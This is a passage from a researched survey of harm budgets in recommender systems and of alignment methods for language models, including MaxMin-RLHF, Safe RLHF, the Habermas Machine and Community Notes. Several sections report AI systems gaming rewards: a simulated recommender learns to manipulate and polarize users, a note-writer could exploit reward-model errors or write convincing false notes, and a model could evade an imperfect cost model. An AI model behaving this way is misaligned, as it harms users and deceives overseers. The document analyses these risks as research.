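The search takes many more evaluations as metrics are added. Trying every combination of ten values for each of six weights takes a million. ACT can split the metrics into small groups and search one group at a time, so three groups of two need only 300. In production, YouTube tunes each weight separately. Chang and colleagues justify this by the low correlation between the metrics, and found that reversing the order in which they tuned two weights left the first one unchanged.

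YouTube repeats this process regularly, for example daily, and fits separate weights for the production system and for every experiment. All versions in an A/B test then have to meet the same floors, so a new model can't look better merely by letting a secondary metric fall.

In a live test, the team used a model version they knew would lower one secondary metric. The metric fell by 13.40% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with ACT. The remaining drop is still nearly three times the 0.8% by which routine retraining usually moves this metric. A likely reason is error in the offline estimate. Across 100 past A/B tests, the estimate's correlation with the real change in the metric was 0.82, which leaves about a third of the variation unexplained. Chang and colleagues don't report how much the correction lowered the main metric.

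They describe the two metrics in their tests only as a property of videos and the ranking of different formats. They mention responsibility as a possible objective and stable incentives for creators as a reason for guardrails, but none of their results concern people outside the platform. Their work is good evidence that an operator can keep a chosen metric near a target level on a huge, constantly changing recommender.

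The same software could limit harm to outsiders only if that harm can be measured one video at a time, because ACT assumes that every metric has a value for each video, such as whether a viewer liked it. It could use a classifier's score for insults, but it would miss harm that builds up over a hundred videos, none of them bad alone.

### Kuaishou and the problem of rare signals

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward over a whole session. The company wanted to maximize watch time while keeping likes, shares and other reactions above minimum levels. In *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023) report that the standard multiplier method worked badly.

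Every view produces some watch time, but a viewer may watch dozens of videos without pressing any button. When one model predicts the weighted sum of both signals, watch time obscures the rarer button presses. Each limit also needs its own multiplier, and testing many combinations of multipliers takes too long when each test requires training a new system.

Their alternative has two stages. The first trains a separate policy for each reaction, as if that reaction were all that mattered. The second trains the main policy to increase watch time without moving far from the others. With a single secondary goal, the ideal probability of choosing a video is

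P(video) ∝ P₂(video) × exp(A / λ)

P₂ is the probability under the policy trained for reactions, and A is the extra watch time the video brings. If the reactions policy picks video P 75% of the time and video Q 25%, and Q has an advantage of 0.5 in watch time, the main policy picks P 65% of the time when λ is 1 and 29% of the time when λ is 0.25.

Cai and colleagues compared the methods on logged data and measured each change against a policy that imitated the existing recommendations. The data include a negative reaction labelled "hate", which viewers gave in 0.048% of cases.

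| Method | Watch time | Likes | "Hate" reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipliers, one prediction model | +1.70% | +12.57% | +28.1% |
| Multipliers, separate models | +1.14% | +11.04% | −8.49% |
| Search for a Pareto-optimal policy | −7.4% | −4.85% | −56.96% |
| Two-stage method | +2.23% | +18.80% | −18.83% |

The top row matters most for harm budgets. A system whose formula included a term for a bad outcome produced 28% more of that outcome, apparently because the signal was too rare to learn from. Serious harms are usually rare too, so a harm term needs its own prediction model. The third row shows that the best method also depends on the operator's priorities. Cai and colleagues reject the Pareto method because it lost watch time, but an operator who cared most about reducing "hate" reactions might accept that loss.

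In a live test on the app, the two-stage method raised watch time by 0.379% and shares by 3.376%, but comments fell by 0.619%. Kuaishou then launched it fully. Comments could fall because the second stage only keeps the policy close to other policies and doesn't guarantee a minimum for any secondary goal. The secondary goals in the live test were all forms of engagement, and the reported results did not include "hate". Even "hate" is a reaction from viewers, so the method has not yet limited harm to anyone who isn't watching.

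### Limits for the worst-affected users

All these limits apply to averages. In the two-item feed, the average harm is 0.02 whether X makes up a third of every user's impressions or a third of users see only X and the rest never see it.

A tail-risk limit rules out the second arrangement. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm among the worst-affected share α of users, such as the worst 5%. Suppose one policy shows each of 100 users two videos that promote crash diets. A second policy shows one such video to 95 users and 21 to each of the other five. Both average two videos per user, but CVaR at 5% is 2 for the first policy and 21 for the second. A learning system can calculate it as

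CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(0, h − t)] / α }

The best t is the level of harm that separates the worst-affected group from everyone else, so the system can learn this boundary along with the policy.

*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) developed algorithms for such limits and tested them on an ad recommendation system. The algorithms earned a lower average reward than ordinary ones but did better in the worst cases. The reward was the number of clicks from each user, so the limit protected the advertiser against users who click very little.

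Singh, Halpern and colleagues applied the idea to users' welfare in *Building Healthy Recommendation Sequences for Everyone* (2020). According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), their recommender maximizes positive feedback while limiting cumulative exposure to a health risk, measured by conditional value at risk (CVaR). The cumulative limit matters because the twentieth crash-diet video may do more damage than the first, and a score for single videos can't capture this.

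Limits on tail harm are harder to enforce than limits on average harm. CVaR at 1% averages over the worst-off 1%, which is only 100 people in a sample of 10,000, so the estimate is noisy. That average can also hide severe harm to one person in a thousand.

It can also miss people whom a new policy makes worse off without putting them in the tail. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from the problem that the policy with the best average result may be worse for certain individuals. They define harm by comparing a person's outcome with what it would have been under another choice. A user whose exposure rises from one crash-diet video to five is harmed in this sense, even if others see 21. This is closer to what people usually mean by harm, but nobody can observe the same person under both policies at once, so the measure depends on stronger assumptions.

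### A harm penalty that changes nothing

Including harm in the objective doesn't guarantee that the ranking will change. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, three of whom worked at Meta, prove this for a platform that never recommends harmful items. Users can still find such items elsewhere. At each step, a user either clicks something on the recommended list or ignores the list and picks from everything available. Let q be the chance that an independent pick is harmful. Then

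P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) × q

If the platform maximizes clicks minus a penalty λ for harm, its objective is

P(click) − λ × P(harm) = (1 + λq) × P(click) − λq

As long as q is fixed, the right-hand side is largest when P(click) is largest, whatever λ is, so the best policy is to recommend the items the user likes most, as if harm were not in the formula. For example, if q is 0.2, a list with a 70% chance of a click beats a list with a 60% chance whether λ is 0 or 100.

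The crucial assumption is that people's tastes never change. Chee and colleagues then let each choice pull a user's tastes towards the chosen item:

new taste = β × original taste + α × chosen item + (1 − α − β) × current taste

Now q depends on what the platform recommends. Suppose the list with a 70% chance of a click consists of violent films and eventually raises q to 0.3, while the other list lowers it to 0.1. The probabilities of harm are 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for the violent list and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for the other. The penalty now affects which list the platform chooses. It chooses the violent list if λ is below 2 and the other list if λ is above 2.

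Repeatedly updating the platform's estimate of the user's tastes does not solve the problem. Suppose the platform finds the best list for the user's current tastes, calculates the tastes this list would produce, and repeats. Every round treats tastes as fixed while choosing the list, so λ has no effect. Chee and colleagues prove that the result can be worse than the best policy by any amount. Their own method calculates how a small change in the recommendations would change the user's eventual tastes, and adjusts the recommendations accordingly.

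They tested it on film ratings from MovieLens, a recommendation site. A film counted as harmful if the parental guide on IMDB, a film database, rated it "severe" for violence, nudity or any of three other categories. The tastes of 100 users came from real ratings, but the model simulated their choices and how their tastes changed. These are the results for two of the five genres:

| Policy | Science fiction: clicks | Science fiction: harm | Fantasy: clicks | Fantasy: harm |
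|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chee and colleagues' method | 0.812 | 0.037 | 0.649 | 0.034 |
| Repeated updating | 0.742 | 0.055 | 0.662 | 0.034 |
| Tastes assumed fixed | 0.749 | 0.054 | 0.603 | 0.040 |
| Random films | 0.385 | 0.129 | 0.223 | 0.082 |

For science fiction, the new method is clearly better on both measures. For fantasy, repeated updating does about as well as the new method and gets slightly more clicks, despite the theorem about its worst case. The headline gain of 77% is relative to recommending films at random, which no platform would do. The gain in the combined objective for science fiction is about 37% relative to the policy that assumes fixed tastes.

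The test assumes that people's tastes follow the same equation the method uses, so it can't show that the method would work on real viewers. The theorem is more useful, but it applies only to platforms that filter out every harmful item. If some harmful items get through, as in the two-item feed, even a simple penalty can change the ranking.

A recommender that can plan around changes in taste can also learn to manipulate users. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) simulates a recommender that learned to identify what kind of user it had, polarize them, and then supply the content they had come to prefer. A crude policy that didn't manipulate anyone earned similar rewards, yet training repeatedly led to the manipulative one. Chee and colleagues' method also steers tastes, partly towards films that users become more likely to click. Only the harm penalty makes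 this steering benign, so an error in the harm labels would matter much more than in a system that takes tastes as given.

### Delayed harm and vulnerable users

Some harm becomes visible only after weeks. An adaptive multiplier rises when the reports arrive, and the harmful item disappears. The reports then stop, the multiplier falls, and the item comes back. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this "replay" and argues that standard constrained methods permit it because they change the objective temporarily and leave everything else unchanged. Its test exposes a system to harmful content, lets the penalty decay, and then presents the same situation again. It proposes that the part of the platform that controls exposure keep a lasting record of past harm.

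Another line of work varies the penalty by person. RankAid, from *First, do no harm* (2026), re-ranks another recommender's output for people who show signs of suicidal thinking. The more vulnerable a user seems, the more it penalizes risky items and promotes therapeutic ones. This makes more sense than the same penalty for everyone, since a film about suicide may be harmless to most viewers. But the test used film ratings, which can't show whether the method helps anyone in distress. A real service would also have to infer people's mental state from their behaviour, which would affect their privacy and anyone it misjudged. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible* (2025) similarly proposes to balance engagement against long-term well-being in health apps, with safety limits that depend on the user's emotional state, but leaves testing to future work.

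### Who sets the budget, and what it leaves out

ACT can find the weights that meet a floor, but somebody has to choose the floor. The live tests defined success as staying close to the existing production system. A guardrail set this way prevents harm from increasing, but it also preserves the current level of harm, even if that level is too high.

*Better Feeds Algorithms That Put People First* (2025), from a group of experts at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, recommends that platforms publish the weights in their ranking formulas and the internal metrics they use to judge product teams. Publishing weights would reveal little about a system like ACT, which may change them every day. Outsiders would most need to see the thresholds, because setting them is the real policy decision.

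The unit of the budget matters too. If a platform limits harm to 0.02 per impression and impressions double, total harm can double within the limit. An operator can also meet the limit by adding harmless filler, which lowers the average without removing any harmful content. A user may care about the share of her feed that is harmful, but someone defamed by a post cares about how many people saw it.

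A harm budget can increase true harm when some harm goes unmeasured. Suppose the two-item feed gains an item Z, with engagement of 0.95, measured harm of 0.005 and true harm of 0.06. The measurement might be too low because Z's insults are in a language the classifier handles badly. The best mixture by the measured figures is now 43% X and 57% Z, which has measured harm of exactly 0.02 but true harm of about 0.051. Without the budget, the feed would have shown only X, and true harm would have been 0.04. The budget raised true harm by replacing some of X with Z, whose harm the classifier mostly misses. The multiplier also falls from 6.67 to 1.43, so managers would conclude that reducing harm now sacrifices less engagement.

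A harm budget can also let the optimizer cancel out safety improvements. If moderators clean up Y and its harm falls from 0.01 to 0.004, keeping the old mixture would reduce average harm to 0.016. But the optimizer will use the spare room in the budget to show X 44% of the time instead of 33%, which raises engagement to 0.889 and returns average harm to 0.02. With a fixed penalty of 6.67 instead of a budget, the optimizer would have shown only Y after the same improvement, with harm of 0.004.

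ACT's second metric may be a real example. Chang and colleagues say the altered model lowers this metric, yet it was 0.39% above the production level with a fixed weight and only 0.03% above with ACT. If a higher value is better, as the use of a floor implies, ACT removed most of the surplus left by the fixed weight, as a search for the smallest sufficient weight should.

An operator can avoid this by keeping a penalty for harm below the cap as well:

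maximize E[r] − λ₀ × E[h] subject to E[h] ≤ b

The fixed penalty λ₀ pushes the ranker to reduce harm even when harm is already below the cap, and the cap still holds if the penalty drifts. The operator then has to justify both the penalty and the cap.

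## Language models trained for agreement among groups or under a harm limit

A language model can affect people who never use it, such as the subject of a letter it drafts. Its developers, like the operators of feeds, have to choose whose interests to count. Researchers have tried both bridging and harm limits as ways to include more people's interests in training.

### How raters' comparisons become a reward

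Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train a model on people's judgments. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe three steps. The developer first trains the model on good examples of the task. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model, called the reward model, learns a score r for each answer that best explains their choices:

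P(a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

If the answers score 2 and 1, the formula predicts that raters will choose the first about 73% of the time. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to maximize

E[r] − β × (distance from the model after the first step)

The penalty β keeps the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well.

Suppose a tenant asks for help writing an angry public review of her landlord. A rater who compares two drafts will probably pick the one the tenant would like better. The landlord's interests affect the reward only if the rater thinks of them or the developer instructs raters to consider them. Otherwise the reward is principal-only, with the rater standing in for the user.

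RLHF can also lose some raters' views. Suppose one group makes up 80% of raters and prefers answer A to answer B nine times out of ten, while the other 20% prefer A one time in ten. In the pooled data A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of comparisons, so A gets the higher score and the model learns to write answers like A for everyone. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the pooled reward must differ from a group's own reward by a minimum amount, which grows as the group's share of raters shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive.

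### A separate reward for each group

Their remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, learns several reward models instead of one. The software assigns each rater to the reward model that best explains her choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats until the groups settle. It then trains a single language model by the worst-off-group rule:

maximize (min over groups g of E[r_g]) − β × (distance from the earlier model)

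At each step the software finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model to please that group.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. The table shows results for one of three pairs of groups with different preferences. Accuracy is how often the single reward model correctly predicted a group's choices. The win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by that group's preferences, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

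| Training | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Win rate, group A | Win rate, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, equal groups | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward, A twice as large | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward, A six times as large | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward, A ten times as large | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

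Once group A is twice as large as group B, the single reward model predicts group B's choices slightly worse than chance. This is good evidence that a pooled reward can fail a minority.

The evidence that MaxMin-RLHF solves the problem is weaker. The researchers seem to have trained it on equal groups, so the fair comparison is with the top row, over which it gains 8 points for group B and 1.5 for group A. The test had only 50 prompts, so if each counts once, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The other two pairs of groups also show gains, but smaller ones of about 1 to 3 points.

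Raters' comparisons also can't supply the common scale that the worst-off-group rule needs, because they give information only about differences between scores. If a developer adds 5 to every score from group B's reward model, the model's predictions of raters' choices stay the same, but B may no longer look worst off. Whoever aligns the scales therefore helps decide which group the training protects.

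The groups were easy to find in this test because the researchers had created two and told the software to look for two. It sorted every user correctly after four rounds. Real raters may disagree about politics, religion and writing style at once, and the software could place a small group inside a larger one. *MPO* (2025), which proposes mixing models after training instead, adds that MaxMin-RLHF is unstable to train and compute-intensive, since it needs several reward models.

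### Statements a whole group can accept

DeepMind avoided the search for groups by predicting each person's approval separately. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked small groups of people in the UK to write down their opinions on questions such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" A language model then wrote 16 candidate statements for each group, and a reward model used each person's written opinion to predict how much they would agree with each candidate.

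To combine n predictions u₁, u₂, … the system uses a social-welfare function, a formula that turns individual values into one value for the group:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + …) / n]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how heavily the formula penalizes inequality. At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary average. As α approaches 1 the result approaches the nth root of the product, and as α grows without limit it approaches the lowest value. Total approval, the product and the minimum in the three-post example therefore correspond to these three cases of the same formula.

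Suppose the system predicts that four people would rate statement A at 6, 6, 6 and 1 on a seven-point scale, and statement B at 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 4. A has the higher average (4.75 against 4.38), but B has the higher product (with a fourth root of 4.37 against 3.83) and the higher minimum (4 against 1).

Bakker and colleagues used the average in their main tests. In more than 70% of comparisons, participants preferred the resulting statements to those from the same base model given only a prompt. They also preferred their favourite machine-written statement to their favourite opinion by another group member 65% of the time, though the group members had written to give their own views, not to find a compromise. On questions that had divided the group, everyone agreed with one of the system's statements in 41% of rounds.

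The system tailored its statements to the opinions it received, rather than writing statements bland enough for anyone to accept. When the researchers secretly left some people's opinions out of the prompt, those people agreed with the resulting statement less, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. This drop in agreement is a rough estimate of what a person loses by being absent, and the loss could be larger for someone whose views differ more from the group's.

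Changing the welfare function did not reliably change the average or the lowest agreement. One possible reason, which Bakker and colleagues point out, is that choosing by the average had already raised agreement among the strongest dissenters. Every rule was also applied to the same 16 statements, so the choice of rule may have mattered little if all 16 were mild compromises. In about half of the rounds, the whole group also began on one side of the question.

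In their printed example, two of three people thought speed limits were mostly fine, though one wanted some of the lower limits reduced. The third wanted lower limits because fast driving kills people, pollutes and saves little time. The system generated a compromise statement describing current limits as "appropriate" and recommending stricter enforcement and more education about how speed affects fuel use and pollution. The statement included some of the third person's reasons but left out her call for lower limits.

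### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues developed this system into the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

It replaces the welfare function with a simulated election. The system uses the reward model's predictions to rank the candidate statements for each participant, and a voting rule picks the winner. The rule keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote. Participants then criticize the winning statement in writing, and the system uses their criticisms to write and rank a new set.

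In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) prefer voting because a welfare function assumes that strength of feeling is comparable between people, and people could gain influence by exaggerating theirs. But rankings discard real differences in strength along with exaggerated ones. Under voting, statement A in the example above beats B by three votes to one, however much the fourth person hates A.

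To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. These mediators were briefly trained volunteers who could earn a bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. This lead is modest, and it doesn't show how the machine would compare with professional mediators.

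The written criticisms helped. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64–68% of cases. They might have done so just because they had put more work into the revision, so the researchers ran another experiment in which one version of the machine received the criticisms and another did not. Groups ranked the statements higher when they came from the version that received the criticisms.

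Participants' own views also moved closer together, which did not happen when people only read each other's opinions. The views shifted toward the majority position, even though the statements did not favour the majority. The first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave the minority more than its share. A minority can therefore lose supporters in the group even as the statement gives its views more weight. The people who changed their minds may have been persuaded by good arguments, as they should be, but they may also have felt pressure to conform.

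Some critics object to the goal of consensus itself. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organized around consensus, and that optimizing for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández argues that the choices of target, training data and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, calls for AI that strengthens the human relationships in democratic participation. The Habermas Machine does little to strengthen them, since participants write to it in private and never talk to each other.

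Tessler and colleagues accept part of this criticism. In the 2026 paper, they treat the voting rule as a visible setting that designers can change, for example to amplify minorities, and leave the live discussion to human moderators or other systems. This is a fair reply to Palomo Hernández, because a published voting rule is easier to dispute than a mediator's private judgment. It doesn't answer Volpe, since every voting rule would still select the statement that people are most likely to endorse.

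People also have to be willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that involved AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, the system will find common ground only among everyone else. *Habermolt* (2026) adds that a fast mediator does not save participants any reading or writing, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. This would let more people take part, but the result would depend on another prediction of their views. With the Habermas Machine, real participants at least check the predictions by rating and ranking the statements.

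### Common ground among peacebuilders

The best-documented field use of these methods took place during the war in Gaza. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from April to July 2024. They held separate online dialogues with Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. They then held a joint dialogue with about 120 people.

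Participants answered questions in their own words and voted on a sample of each other's answers, and software predicted the missing votes. The team then selected answers in two ways. One was the minimum rule from the three-post example, applied to the groups' agreement rates. But with many subgroups, by age or religion for example, one wrong prediction about a small subgroup can exclude a good answer. The team therefore also used the Community Notes model, keeping answers for which

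√(slant² + (intercept − 2)²)

was below a threshold. An answer passes if it has a high intercept and little slant.

GPT-4 combined the selected answers into short statements, and people from every side reviewed the wording. The final vote used no predictions. Five demands to world leaders each won at least 90% agreement in every group, and all three groups ranked the same one first: "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages." The lowest agreement for any of the ten published statements, which included messages to residents of the region, was 84%.

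Besides the algorithms, the process relied on people to draw a distinction that no ranking formula would have supplied. Israeli participants had called any justification of the attack of 7 October 2023 a red line, which worried people who wanted to discuss its causes. In a small meeting held between two of the dialogues, facilitators and stakeholders from both sides agreed that calling the attack morally right would cross the line but explaining why it happened would not.

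Konya and colleagues call the project a case study rather than research, and warn that it doesn't represent Israelis or Palestinians in general. Everyone involved already worked for peace. The project had no control group, so it is unclear whether an ordinary vote on statements by a skilled human writer would have done as well. The project does show that people can use bridging measures in a real conflict, in three languages, and get a result that all sides endorse in a plain vote.

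It also shows how political the choice of groups is. The organizers made Palestinian citizens of Israel a separate group because a two-way split could have marginalized them. Software that learns groups from voting patterns might not have separated them. Moats and Ganguly (2025) are more sceptical about such projects in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*. They reviewed the OpenAI programme in which Konya and colleagues' approach originated, found that its ten teams shared several largely unspoken assumptions, and called for other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the tech industry.

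### Training on predicted approval across a divide

The peacebuilders' statements came from a model that nobody had trained for bridging. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes such training, called reinforcement learning from community feedback, for AI programs that write Community Notes. Coleman and Baxter, who co-wrote the paper, help run Community Notes at X.

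A reward model would first predict how different types of raters would score a draft. The software would then calculate the note intercept from these predicted ratings and use it as the reward. In the simple model from the Community Notes example, the raters are at +1 and −1, and μ = 0.3. If the predicted ratings for a draft are 0.9 on one side and 0.3 on the other, its reward is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. A calmer draft with predicted ratings of 0.75 and 0.7 gets a reward of 0.725 − 0.3 = 0.425, so training would push the writer towards the calmer style, even though one side likes it less.

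Li and colleagues report no test of this method. AI-written notes on X have qualified for display more often than human-written ones, but this doesn't show the method works, because X hasn't disclosed which models most of the AI writers use. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for a different method, which trains a model on which papers scientists cite and doesn't require approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

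A writer may learn to exploit errors in the predictions. Suppose it produces 16 drafts that all have a true score of 0.30, and the predicted scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest predicted score will be about 0.48 on average, above the display threshold of 0.40, although that draft is no better than the others. During training, the writer can try far more than 16 drafts and find larger errors.

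Under the proposal, only people rate the published notes, and these raters would usually reject such a draft. This protects readers but takes up raters' time. Li and colleagues worry that AI could overwhelm the raters with notes, and suggest reusing approved notes on similar posts.

Raters can't catch an error that they believe themselves. Li and colleagues warn that a model could learn to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are wrong. They propose giving raters two AI assistants, one to argue against the note and one to defend it. This could help raters catch a misquoted source, but less so a misconception that both assistants share.

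They also expect the writer to settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style if its only reward is the predicted score. They propose rewarding novelty as well, but give no formula for it. One may be hard to find, because a reward model has the least data on new styles and its predictions about them are the least reliable.

### Helpfulness under a limit on harm

All of these methods count only people who rate or write something, which leaves out the landlord in the tenant's review. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to count harm to people like him, though its stated goal is a model that is both helpful and safe.

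Raters answer separate questions about helpfulness and harm. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, and a rater can record both judgments. With separate questions, raters agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

Raters also label each answer safe or unsafe. An answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 written categories of harm. A reward model R learns from the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model C learns from the harm comparisons and the labels. The labels make zero cost the boundary between unsafe answers, which are above it, and safe ones, which are below it. The rewards in MaxMin-RLHF have no meaningful zero.

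Dai and colleagues wanted to require C ≤ 0 for every answer the model might give. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average instead:

maximize E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

A larger d makes the limit stricter. During training, the multiplier on harm adjusts to the level of harm measured, as in the harm budgets for recommenders.

As in a feed, a limit on average harm can allow a serious harm. Nine answers about cooking, each with a harm score of −1, would more than offset a tenth that gives instructions for stalking someone and scores +5.

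Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. On their test prompts, the share of answers that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. People also found the final model more helpful. Its gain on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, implies that it would beat the original on helpfulness in about 89% of comparisons.

Many of the test prompts were deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers, so 53% was not the rate in ordinary use. Some also came from the same attacks that supplied training prompts, which probably made the test easier. Each round added new data and more training, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the limit.

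A comparison with fixed penalties better isolates the effect of the limit. The researchers tried seven penalties from 0.01 to 100. The extreme penalties improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and the moderate ones, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjustable multiplier. GPT-4 judged this comparison. A finer search between 1 and 2 might have found a better fixed penalty.

The cost model makes mistakes too. The version that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified about 86% of test answers as safe or unsafe. A language model trained to be helpful could learn to give harmful answers that the cost model misses, like item Z in the feed example.

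Later researchers have changed the limit in several ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee that the finished model meets its limit, and tries to provide one that holds with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost as the model writes each answer, without changing the trained model, which could let an operator tighten the limit without retraining. Even a better guarantee covers only the harm that the cost model recognizes.

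### Written rules for people outside the conversation

In Safe RLHF, the landlord's protection depends on the list of 14 categories and how a rater applies it. If the tenant's review is unfair but fits none of the categories, its cost score can stay below zero. If it fits one, a rater who has never met the landlord decides how bad it is.

Developers also publish broader rules. In the January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic names itself, operators and users as Claude's principals. It asks Claude to still care about the wellbeing of other people in a conversation, for example by being honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. Under this rule, Claude would write the tenant's review of the landlord as sharply as the tenant wants but would not invent complaints.

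This rule covers far more situations than a list of harms, but it describes what Anthropic wants, unlike Dai and colleagues' 2.45%, which measures what a model did. To get a comparable figure, someone would have to run many negotiations and record how often the model deceived the other party and how that party fared. The result would depend on who judged what counts as considerate.

Developers could instead ask the people affected. Tessler and colleagues give the example of donor kidneys in the United States, where patients, doctors and advocates helped replace an allocation formula that many considered unfair to the elderly and people in urgent need. The new formula weighs ten variables and won wide praise, but the process took 20 years. An AI mediator might make such a consultation much shorter. Someone would still have to find and invite the people affected, which is possible for kidney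 patients but much harder for everyone a chatbot's users might write about.

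## Why few operators have adopted these objectives

In June 2025, X began testing whether it could use the idea behind Community Notes to find popular posts as well as corrections. According to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on*, the test started with a very small group of Community Notes contributors in the United States. X chose some of them for their range of viewpoints, which it inferred from existing Community Notes data, and the rest at random.

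Participants occasionally saw a prompt under a post that had drawn suitable early likes. They could then rate the post and pick from reasons such as "it makes a meaningful point", "it's funny" or "it doesn't interest me", as Engadget's *X tests... centrism* describes. These reasons could help X distinguish a joke that both sides enjoy from an argument that both sides accept. X planned to use the answers to develop an open-source algorithm for finding posts that people with different perspectives like.

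The ratings did not affect a post's reach. According to Social Media Today, X said only that the ratings might "help spotlight" such posts in the future. Coleman, who leads Community Notes, told Axios that X's data show a lot of agreement even on controversial issues, and that the pilot had the potential "to change the world".

On 24 July 2025, X announced that ratings would start to have a visible effect for other people in the pilot, according to The Express Tribune's *X introduces experiment using Community Notes to identify popular posts* (2025). Posts with good enough ratings got a label telling readers that people from different perspectives seemed to like them. In the announcement, quoted in *X is changing Community Notes to show posts liked by users* (2025), X called the algorithm "very basic" and said it would expand the test gradually.

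It is not publicly known whether X later expanded the pilot, ended it or used its ratings in the feed. The feed weights that X published in August 2026 include no term for approval across viewpoints.

### A heavier weight for friends' replies

X changed its feed much faster in the summer of 2026, when it wanted to show people more posts from their friends. In June, Elon Musk called for a complete overhaul of the algorithm. Bier, then X's head of product, said that X needed to show posts that preserve long-term relationships between users, instead of optimizing only for consumption, according to Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026).

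On 13 July Bier announced a "small tweak" that made posts more visible to mutuals, people who follow each other. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reports that he said missing data had made friends appear less often in replies, so the reply section felt like a battleground with strangers. In August he made the stronger claim that a "15x boost" for friends' posts had sharply reduced rage bait.

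X's published code appears to add the boost to a reply's weight rather than multiply the weight. In August 2026, an ordinary reply had a weight of 5, and a reply between accounts that follow each other got 15 more, for a total of 20. Suppose a friend's holiday photo has a 1% chance of a reply and a stranger's provocative post has a 4% chance. Before the boost, replies added 0.05 to the photo's score and 0.20 to the provocative post's. With the boost, they add 0.20 to both. The stranger's post keeps the same score but faces stronger competition from friends' posts. The boost also raises the scores of friends' provocative posts.

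Nobody outside X has confirmed the effect on rage bait. Digital Trends' *X is teaching its AI algorithm something social networks once understood* noted in July that X had not disclosed how it would measure success. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* said its reporter's own feed seemed to contradict the effect, though this is only one person's impression.

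The pilot needed recruited raters, a new algorithm and a slow expansion, while the reply change needed a different weight and a list of who follows whom. The reply change also served X's interest in keeping users, whereas the pilot's benefits to X were more speculative.

### What operators use in late 2026

A label beside a post gives readers more information but doesn't directly change the post's score. A term in the ranking objective changes what everyone sees, including people who ignore labels. Most public adoption of diverse approval has been of labels:

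| Operator | Measure | Where it acts | Whose judgement it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Meta | Community Notes | Label beside a post | Raters who usually disagree |
| X | Posts liked across viewpoints | Label, last known to be visible only within the pilot | Raters with different viewpoints |
| Facebook | Approval by different kinds of users | Order of comments from 2021, current use unclear | Users who react to comments |
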